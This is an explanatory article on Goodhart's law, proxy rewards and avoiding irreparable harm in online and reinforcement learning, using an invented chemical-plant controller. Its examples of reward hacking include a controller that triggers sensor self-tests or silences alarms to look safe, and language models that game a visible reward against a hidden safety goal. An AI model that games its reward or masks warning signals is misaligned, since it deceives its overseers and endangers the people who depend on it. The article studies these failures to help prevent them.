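# Goodhart's Law and Catastrophe: How a Reward for Avoiding Disaster Can Mislead a Learner

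## Rounds, payoffs and irreparable harm

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of progress towards a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once people or machines optimise the measure. It began in 1975 as an economist's remark about British monetary policy, and researchers now apply it to machine learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a number its designers chose. The law matters most where some errors are irreparable. A robot can drop a thousand boxes while learning to stack them, but a robot learning to operate on patients can't make mistakes so freely. If its designers train it with a number that stands in for safety, its patients' safety depends on how closely that number follows the real danger.

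### A learner that acts in rounds

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that must perform well while they are still learning. Time is divided into rounds, and in each round the learner sees a situation (such as a traffic scene or a set of gauge readings), takes an action and may receive feedback. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible situation. The payoff is a number that scores the action. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change which situations come next, the payoff is usually called the reward.

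Theorists grade a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it does than some reference policy. Write $x_t$ for the situation in round $t$, $y_t$ for the learner's action, $\mu$ for the payoff and $\pi$ for the reference policy. Over $T$ rounds the standard regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, y_t).$$

The reference is often the best policy available. In work on learners that can ask for help, the reference is the policy of a mentor, an outside adviser who, when asked, shows the action they would take.

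The usual target is sublinear regret, which means that total regret may grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round goes to zero. Suppose total regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$. It reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, while the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If each unit of regret is a wrecked vehicle, a fleet controller with this regret meets the textbook standard even though it wrecks 1,000 vehicles in its first million trips.

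Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that aiming for sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They ask instead for subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not just the average per round, goes to zero as the planned number of rounds $T$ grows. The total can shrink even with more rounds to add up because the learner knows $T$ from the start and can set itself a stricter standard throughout a longer run.

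### Why theory lets the learner try everything

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. This is sensible as long as no single try causes irreparable harm. Nearly all of the theory assumes that none will, though the assumption is not always easy to spot.

Standard online learning compares the learner with the reference policy on the same sequence of situations. If the learner's blunder produced a bad situation, the reference policy is evaluated in it too, so the comparison leaves out the blunder's later consequences. Reinforcement learning allows actions to have lasting effects, but theorists commonly assume either that someone resets the learner to its starting point at intervals, or that any situation can be reached from any other under some policy, a condition called ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter remark in *Curiosity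 Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an ergodic world contains no real danger, because the learner can recover from everything. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes the practical objection that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored them to any useful extent.

Some guarantees build another version of the assumption into their definition of success. They require only that the learner eventually does as well as possible from whatever state it is in by then. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the flaw with a toy problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two actions, one leading to high payoffs forever and the other to low ones, and it can't know in advance which is which. A learner that picks wrongly ends up in Hell,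 where all actions are equally bad, so it meets this definition of success because no learner could do better from there.

The toy problem also shows why the assumption is hard to drop. A learner that can find out about an action only by taking it must either pass up a possible paradise or risk a possible disaster. Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about learners that are sure to become optimal, in this forgiving sense, in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal payoffs forever, such a learner is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" here means that it can no longer even bring about its own destruction, which for a capable agent is a large loss of power over its surroundings.

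A system can do some of its dangerous learning in a laboratory, where mistakes do little harm. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a sufficiently general system will sooner or later meet situations that no laboratory prepared it for, and that learned systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use "catastrophe" for "any kind of irreparable harm". Harm is irreparable if no one can undo it or make up for it later. For example, if a surgical robot cuts the wrong artery and the patient dies, later flawless operations don't make up for the death. The word therefore covers much smaller events than it does in ordinary speech. It includes attacks on critical infrastructure, serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle.

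Under this definition, a round either contains a catastrophe or it does not. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it counts a wrecked van and a failed power grid the same. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a graded definition, under which performance is catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold.

With the yes-or-no definition, the natural score for an action is its survival chance, the probability that the round passes without catastrophe, given that none has happened before. This is the true payoff for a learner whose only task is to avoid catastrophe. Multiplying the survival chances of all the rounds gives the chance of getting through the whole run.

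### Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely give a learner its true payoff, so the learner receives a proxy payoff or estimates one from data. A programmer may write the proxy by hand, for instance as a count of software tests passed, or a model may infer it from people's choices between examples of behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the process as compressing rich human values into a signal with far fewer dimensions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating any reward function for a complex real-world task as a proxy for the objective, not as its definition. A learned proxy may be accurate for the behaviour in its training data but inaccurate for the new behaviour that optimisation finds.

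Charles Goodhart encountered the problem at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he and his colleagues estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relation looked stable. This was one reason the Bank gave up its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because a stable relation would let it control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for.

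Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the problem to the change of rules, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks now competed for deposits and pushed their rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. The relation for narrow money, however, held up. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he observed in what he calls a "jocular footnote" that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses.

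The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability. McIntyre (2000) notes that her wording is shorter and more general than Goodhart's.

In Goodhart's case, the regularity broke because banks and borrowers responded to a new policy. In a learning system, the learner's own search for higher payoff can break the relationship between the proxy and the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues describe how this typically happens. Optimising the proxy at first improves performance on the true objective, but past a certain point, more optimisation makes it worse. They generated a wide range of small simulated decision problems, paired true payoffs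 with proxies at varying distances from them, and found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and many imperfect proxies can be optimised without causing this drop.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the name for scoring well on the proxy payoff while doing badly on the true objective. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles endlessly to collect bonus items and never follows the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

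$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the payoff that a policy can expect to collect. A switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is in fact a step back.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner pays the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Paying for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms earns the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner. Leaving something out of a payoff therefore doesn't always make it hackable, and it can be hard to tell by inspection which omissions do.

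Hackability concerns what could go wrong, so judging whether reward hacking has occurred requires a standard for poor performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a base policy, such as typical human driving, as that standard. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

Current systems still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in which language models played text versions of small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without training on the tasks, the models scored high on the visible reward but fell short on the hidden objective. Training on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models settled into locally rewarding strategies before finding safer ones.

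Nobody was harmed in those grid worlds or in the boat race. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. That works only if someone notices the failure and can try again, which an irreparable error rules out.

### A controller with two valve settings

In an invented example, an automatic controller at a chemical plant chooses between two valve settings in each round, a cautious one (A) and a fast one (B). The designers want the controller to avoid catastrophe, so they give it a reward of 1 for every round without an alarm and 0 for every round with one.

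| Setting | Catastrophe | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A (cautious) | once in 1,000,000 rounds | once in 100 rounds |
| B (fast) | once in 1,000 rounds | once in 1,000 rounds |

B sets off a tenth as many alarms as A and causes a thousand times as many catastrophes. A and B rank differently in the two columns because the danger of B lies in a part of the plant that has no sensor. Rewarding the controller for avoiding alarms still makes some sense, since an alarm can indicate real trouble where the plant does have sensors. But always choosing A and always choosing B are the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues describe, so the alarm payoff is hackable. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, a controller that switches to B is also reward hacking if human operators have so far run the plant on A. If the operators had always used B, a controller that chose B would not be reward hacking by that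 standard, although the payoff would be just as misleading.

The controller's only other source of information is an on-call engineer who knows the plant and, when asked, shows which setting they would choose. Each request is called a query. The engineer's time is limited, so the controller should need fewer queries per round as it learns.

The model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell has no counterpart to the alarm payoff. Its payoff for each setting is the survival chance, correct by assumption. The learner never observes this payoff, since in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. The analysis uses the payoff to measure how well the learner does, but the learner gets all its feedback from the mentor's answers. A wrong payoff cannot mislead such a learner, because it doesn't use the payoff to make decisions. The problem arises when designers want a signal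 in every round, with or without the engineer, and replace the survival chance with something they can measure. At this plant they can measure the alarm, and a controller that learns to maximise quiet rounds will settle on B.

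## The payoff that would be correct

Suppose the designers of the chemical plant could give the controller the chance of survival itself instead of the alarm signal. They would still have to decide how to combine the payoffs from many rounds into one goal, which Plaut and colleagues do by multiplying them.

### Why the payoffs multiply

Write $S_t$ for the event that round $t$ passes without catastrophe. The chain rule of probability gives

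$$\Pr(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_T) = \Pr(S_1)\,\Pr(S_2 \mid S_1) \cdots \Pr(S_T \mid S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t .$$

Each factor is by definition the survival chance of one round, $\mu_t$. The rule holds for any events, so the rounds need not be independent. Suppose 1 valve in 100 has a hidden crack, and a cracked valve always bursts in the first round. The survival chance is then 0.99 in round 1 and 1 in every later round, because a valve that survived round 1 has no crack. The product is 0.99 for a run of any length. Someone who treated the rounds as independent and gave each a 1% risk would put the chance of surviving 100 rounds at 37%.

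Products are awkward to work with, so theorists often take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mu_t .$$

The logarithm of a larger number is larger, so whatever maximises the product also maximises the sum of logarithms. The logarithm of 0.99 is about −0.01, that of 0.5 is about −0.69, and that of 0 is minus infinity. A small risk therefore lowers the sum of logarithms by about as much as it lowers an ordinary sum, while a certain catastrophe makes the sum of logarithms minus infinity, however many other rounds are safe. In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues write the regret with logarithms, which requires them to assume that no payoff is exactly zero.

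The two forms can rank policies differently when the situations the learner meets depend on chance. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of surviving in each run, and another has a 90% chance in half of the runs and a 20% chance in the other half. The second policy is safer overall, at 55%, but its average logarithm is lower (−0.86 against −0.69). The logarithmic form is cautious here, since it never makes a policy look safer than it is.

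The two gaps also differ when the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving and the learner has a 1 in 100 million chance, the gap between the products is below 0.0001, which looks excellent. The gap between the logarithms is 9.2, because it depends on the ratio of the two chances.

### Adding, averaging and looking one round ahead

A learner can have the correct payoff in every round and still choose badly if it combines the payoffs in the wrong way. Suppose one plan has a payoff of 0.99 in each of 100 rounds, and another has a payoff of 1 in the first 99 rounds and 0 in the last. Both sum to 99, so a learner that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer either. Yet its chance of surviving is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, under the first plan and zero under the second. Adding the payoffs lets 99 safe rounds make up for a fatal one, even though the harm is irreparable.

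An average over rounds doesn't reflect how many rounds there are. With 10,000 rounds and a 1% risk in each, the average risk is 1%, which may look tolerable, but the chance of surviving them all is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $e^{-100}$, which is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. The geometric mean of the chances of surviving each round, the $T$-th root of their product, has the same flaw, since here it is 0.99. Plaut and colleagues make this point about a 2023 result by Siddharth Barman and others, who bounded regret for the geometric mean. Applied to safety, that bound guarantees that the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero, but not that the total does.

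Maximising each payoff separately goes wrong when an action affects later rounds. Suppose maintenance at the plant carries a small risk, so that skipping it raises today's payoff from 0.999 to 1 but lowers each of the next 100 payoffs from 1 to 0.99. A controller that maximises only the current payoff skips the maintenance and has a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 99.9% if it had done the maintenance.

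Standard regret does not capture this mistake either, because it evaluates the mentor on the same 100 dangerous rounds. The learner even scores slightly better than the mentor because its first day was safer. For this reason, when the later paper by Plaut and colleagues studies actions with lasting effects, it starts the learner and mentor in the same state and then follows each along its own path.

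### Why the total risk has to shrink

By the same arithmetic, sublinear regret is too weak a target. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe, and the learner runs the same small risk in each of $T$ rounds. The learner's regret, measured by adding payoffs, is then the sum of these risks.

| Risk per round | Total risk | Survival, 10,000 rounds | Survival, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
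| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | about $e^{-100}$ | about $e^{-1000}$ |
| $1/T$ | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| $1/T^{1.5}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 99% | 99.9% |

A learner with a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round has sublinear regret, yet its chance of survival goes to zero as runs get longer, because the number of rounds grows faster than the risk per round falls. If the total risk is instead held at a constant $c$, spread evenly over a long run, the chance of survival is about $e^{-c}$, and planning for more rounds doesn't improve it. The learner's chance of survival approaches the mentor's only when the total risk goes to zero, which is what subconstant regret requires.

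### When adding is safe

Addition misleads in these examples because the total risk is large. Write $r_t = 1 - \mu_t$ for the risk in round $t$ and $R$ for the sum of all the risks. The chance that the first catastrophe comes in round $t$ is the chance of getting that far times $r_t$, so it is at most $r_t$. Adding these chances over all rounds shows that the chance of catastrophe is at most $R$. In the other direction, $1 - r_t$ is never more than $e^{-r_t}$, so the survival chance is at most $e^{-R}$. Together,

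$$1 - e^{-R} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{catastrophe}) \;\le\; R .$$

If $R$ is 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is between 0.995% and 1%, so adding the risks introduces almost no error. If $R$ is 1, the chance is anywhere between 63% and 100%. The two plans that both sum to 99 have a total risk of 1, but their chances of catastrophe are at almost opposite ends of that range.

Plaut and colleagues prove a version of this for regret. If the mentor is at least as safe as the learner in every round, their survival chances differ by no more than their summed payoffs do. The condition matters because the two plans have equal sums but survival chances 37 percentage points apart. In their proof, they meet the condition by giving the learner no credit for rounds in which it is safer than the mentor. A learner whose additive regret goes to zero then also avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

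Sometimes the sum is itself the right goal. For example, a fleet that loses one van can lose another, and the owner cares how many are wrecked. Plaut and colleagues interpret the additive regret as the "total amount of irreversible damage".

### Paying only for survival

A designer can also make addition exact by changing the rewards the learner adds up. The designer treats catastrophe as an absorbing state, which the system never leaves once it enters. The learner gets a reward of 0 during the run and 1 at the end if the system is not in that state. The expected sum of rewards is then the probability of surviving the run.

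The timing of the reward is essential. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for every round the system survives. A plan with 99 safe rounds and certain catastrophe in the 100th earns 99. A plan with a 2% risk in the first round and none afterwards earns only 98 on average, although it has a 98% chance of surviving every round. Rewarding each round survived therefore favors the plan that is certain to end in catastrophe.

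Working backwards from the final payment recovers the product. Let $V_t$ be the chance of surviving from round $t$ to the end, with $V_{T+1} = 1$. For a fixed sequence of payoffs,

$$V_t = \mu_t V_{t+1} .$$

The value of an action is the chance of surviving it times the chance of surviving everything that follows. In the maintenance example, doing the work has a value of 0.999 × 1 and skipping it has a value of 1 × 0.37, so a controller that maximises $V_t$ does the work.

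A run without a planned end has no final round in which to give the reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a reward that depends only on a record of whether a failure has happened. The reward is 1 in every round before the first failure and 0 in every round after it. Over an endless run, the average reward is 1 if the system never fails and 0 if it ever does, so its expected value is the probability of never failing. This works whatever the environment's probabilities are. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends the approach to a much larger family of goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually".

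### What risk a penalty leaves worth taking

Designers usually want a plant to produce something as well as survive. A common method is to reward output and subtract a fixed penalty for failure. Suppose an action raises the reward by $g$ and the probability of catastrophe by $r$, and let $C$ be the full cost of a catastrophe to the agent, including the rewards it can no longer earn. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the action whenever $g > rC$, that is, whenever

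$$r < \frac{g}{C} .$$

At the plant, suppose the fast setting B earns 500 dollars more per round than the cautious setting A but adds a risk of disaster of about 1 in 1,000. If $C$ is 100,000 dollars, the added risk costs 100 dollars per round on average, and the controller chooses B. It switches to A only once $C$ exceeds about 500,000 dollars. At a million dollars it rejects B, but it would still accept any added risk below 1 in 2,000 in exchange for 500 dollars. A controller that ran a risk close to that limit in every round would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 2,000 rounds.

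Discounting makes the agent accept more risk when the harm is delayed. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies each reward or penalty by $\gamma$ for every round of delay, so a catastrophe $N$ rounds away counts as a cost of only $\gamma^N C$ today. The agent accepts any risk below $g / (\gamma^N C)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a gain of 500 dollars and a cost of a million dollars, it accepts a risk of up to 0.05% if the catastrophe would be immediate and up to 7.6% if it would come 500 rounds later. If the catastrophe is more than about 756 rounds away, the agent accepts it even when it is certain.

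A score for safety alone has the same weakness if it is discounted. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a score of $1 - \lambda^n$ for a run that first fails after $n$ rounds, and 1 for a run that never fails. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to fail after 500 rounds scores 0.993, while a policy that fails at once 1% of the time and otherwise never fails scores 0.990. The best policy under this score delays failure as long as possible, which is a different goal from avoiding it.

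Penalties do better in a deterministic system, where each action has a single fixed outcome. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure whenever it can, and that a larger penalty does no harm. A safe action in such a system carries no risk, so the penalty only has to outweigh the largest possible gain from an unsafe one.

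Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large is large enough. One of their examples is a car that is already going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Let $H$ be the longest possible delay between the moment when failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself, and suppose the agent pays the penalty $C$ in every round after failing. With rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, unsafe actions are always worse than safe ones if

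$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max} .$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per round is enough when the delay is at most 10 rounds. A delay of 500 rounds requires about 151, and a delay of 1,000 rounds about 23,000. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, so a designer who underestimates the delay can set the penalty far too low.

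When outcomes depend on chance, the right penalty also depends on other features of the environment. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In one of its examples, the agent loses 1 point for each step. If the penalty for reaching the unsafe state is also only 1, the best policy is to head straight there, because that stops the losses. With a penalty above 2, the best policy is to avoid the unsafe state. Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing an enormous penalty to be sure it is large enough can, in practice, cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

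Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward is sure to work if the designer chooses it without knowing the environment's probabilities. For any such reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are probabilities under which the policy that earns the most reward is a poor one for safety. Discounted totals depend mainly on the early rounds, so in the proof the decisive event can come late enough to have almost no effect on the total.

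Still, a good reason to discount is that it makes the problem learnable. Suppose one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other fails with a tiny unknown probability $\delta$ each time. A learner that must stay safe forever has to find out which is which, and no fixed number of trials is enough for every possible $\delta$. Discounting makes distant failures matter less, so either action scores well if $\delta$ is small enough, and the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

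### Which goals a reward can express

The difficulty with penalties raises the broader question of what rewards can express. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier history. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might follow, and for each definition they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

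One example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so a policy that repeats the same action is also optimal. No reward therefore makes only the two acceptable policies optimal. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must never change direction. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or shows that none exists. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure of the environment may have no correct reward to give.

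Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked instead what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- completeness: any two gambles can be compared;
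- transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles;
- independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better;
- continuity: if one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four axioms guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov by requiring that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor $\gamma$, which may depend on the step. The task of taking different actions in two states violates this axiom, but the axiom holds again if the agent has a suitable memory.

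Avoiding catastrophe passes the test. Suppose a safe step has reward 0 and $\gamma = 1$, and a catastrophe has reward −1 and $\gamma = 0$, so that nothing after it counts. The expected total is then minus the probability of catastrophe. This works because the discount depends on what happened, whereas a fixed discount of 0.99 would make the penalty for a catastrophe smaller the later it occurred.

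Goals that combine safety with output can violate independence. Suppose the owner wants as much output as possible with a risk of at most 1% over the run. A slow plan yields 10 tonnes at a risk of 1%, and a rushed plan yields 20 tonnes at 2%, so the owner prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the plant carries out the plan or shuts down safely with no output. The rushed plan then yields 10 tonnes on average at a risk of 1%, and the slow plan yields 5 tonnes at 0.5%. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the rushed plan. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that a constraint of this kind can cause the violation.

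An owner who would accept no added risk for any amount of output violates continuity instead. This owner prefers surviving with high output to surviving with low output, and prefers either to catastrophe. Continuity requires some gamble between high output and catastrophe to be exactly as good as surviving with low output for certain. But this owner considers any gamble with a chance of catastrophe worse, so no such gamble exists. A finite penalty for catastrophe can't represent this preference, because enough extra output would always justify some added risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that designers know what the five axioms require before they write a reward, and that they stay open to other ways of describing a goal.

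## How a stand-in for safety departs from the real risk

The chemical plant's designers cannot measure its chance of survival, so their controller learns from alarms and settles on setting B. Over 1,000 rounds, that choice lowers the chance of survival from 99.9% to 37%.

| Setting | Proxy payoff (chance of no alarm) | True payoff (survival chance) | Survival over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
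| A (cautious) | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 99.9% |
| B (fast) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 37% |

The proxy payoff is exactly right for B but understates the safety of A by a little under 0.01. This reverses the ranking, because the true payoffs differ by only about 0.001. A proxy can thus lead a learner into danger without making the dangerous action look safer than it is. Multiplying the payoffs over many rounds doesn't correct the ranking. A controller that mistook the proxy payoffs for survival chances would calculate a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds on B and about a 1 in 23,000 chance on A.

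Proxies fail in several ways, and the remedy depends on the type of failure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and add that these often occur together.

### Lucky measurements

The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than noise. Suppose a measurement $M$ is the sum of the true quality $G$ and a random error. The option with the highest $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it probably also had a favourable error, so its true quality is likely to be lower than its score. If $G$ and the error are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the best estimate of $G$ after a measurement of $m$ is

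$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, m .$$

When the two variances are equal, half of an outstanding score is luck on average.

Suppose the plant has an old setting with a long record of one failure per 1,000 rounds. Engineers try 100 new settings for 100 rounds each on a test rig, where failures do no harm. If every new setting fails once in 100 rounds on average, about 37 of them will pass the test without a failure. A controller that judges settings only by their observed failure rates will replace the old setting with one that is ten times as dangerous.

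*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, 100 rounds without a failure give an estimated rate of 1 in 102, not zero, and the controller keeps the old setting. Manheim and Garrabrant still consider the mechanism unavoidable for any inexact measure. Bayes' rule corrects the estimates, but it could not identify the safe setting if one of the 37 really were safe.

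The alarm rates of A and B, however, are exact long-run rates, so noise doesn't explain the choice of B. Counting alarms for another million rounds would only strengthen the controller's evidence for B.

### Beyond the range of the data

In the extremal mechanism, a proxy works well in the situations where people observed it, but optimisation then pushes the system out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the relationship between the proxy and the goal may fail there because the designers fitted too simple a model or because the relationship itself changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit.

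Suppose faster flow flushes residue out of the plant's pipes but eventually strains them, so that the number of catastrophes per million rounds at a flow of $x$ is

$$r(x) = 10 - x + \frac{x^5}{1000} .$$

Operators have only ever used flows between 0 and 2. In that range the last term never exceeds 0.032, so the designers overlook it, fit the line $10 - x$ and reward the controller for lowering the predicted number of catastrophes. The controller raises the flow to 10, where the line predicts no catastrophes and the true number is 100. The true number falls to about 7 at a flow of 3.8 and then climbs, so a controller that stopped near 3.8 would have made the plant safer.

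*Embedded Agency* describes such failures as harder to anticipate than the effects of noise, because the system's behaviour changes sharply. Records of normal operation can't rule them out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. The correlation sets no limit on how low the true reward can be for actions that the reference policy never takes.

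### Acting on a symptom

In the causal mechanism, the measurements are accurate and the model is right, but using them changes the relationship they describe. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the original figures wrong.

Suppose excess pressure at the plant makes a pipe vibrate, which sets off an alarm. The alarm rate is a good guide to the pressure as long as nobody interferes. An operator can silence the alarm by clamping the pipe to stop the vibration, or by disconnecting the siren, but neither lowers the pressure. Lowering the pressure removes the danger, but it also makes the alarm less useful, because the few remaining alarms come mostly from other causes, such as faulty sensors. A controller that learns only from alarms earns the same payoff for clamping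 the pipe as for lowering the pressure, so it has no reason to prefer the one that removes the danger.

The same problem could arise in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of heavy optimisation against a learned reward, describes a hypothetical case in which a reward model learns to score answers by their length, because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

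### A measure the learner can influence

Manheim and Garrabrant call the mechanism adversarial when one party chooses the measure and another party, with different goals, undermines it. Their best-known example is a story, perhaps untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

A learner can do this without any intention to deceive. Suppose the plant's sensors run a self-test on request and cannot sound an alarm in that round. Operators request the test once a month, so the designers never considered its effect on the alarm rate. A controller that is rewarded for rounds without an alarm will learn by trial and error to request the test in every round. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the controller has found a previously constant cause of the measure and started to vary it.

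People can also exploit the designers' choice of measure before the designers pick a setting. Suppose a contractor earns more when output is high and knows that the designers will adopt the quietest setting on offer. The contractor can propose settings that shift the strain to pipes without sensors, and the designers will then choose the one the contractor prefers.

### What the payoff leaves out

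The original problem with B is that it is dangerous in a part of the plant that has no sensor, so the alarm payoff omits that part. This can happen without a contractor or a trick. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why optimisation tends to make such an omission worse.

In their model, a person's utility rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

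If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore identify when the outcome is ruinous, which takes two conditions:

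- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the attribute's minimum is low enough for that level. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it. Conversely, without the first condition, there is some proxy that the robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

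To illustrate the theorem, suppose a maintenance crew at the plant has 10 hours a week to divide between the half with sensors and the half without. Each half causes $10/h$ catastrophes per 100,000 rounds if it gets $h$ hours of maintenance a week.

| Hours, half with sensors | Hours, half without | Catastrophes per 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 11.1 |
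| 9.9 | 0.1 | 101 |

If the alarm rate follows the risk in the half with sensors, every hour the controller moves there reduces alarms. The first few hours also make the plant safer, which would encourage anyone watching. But the controller has no reason to stop at five hours, and the plant's overall risk grows without limit as the other half's share approaches zero.

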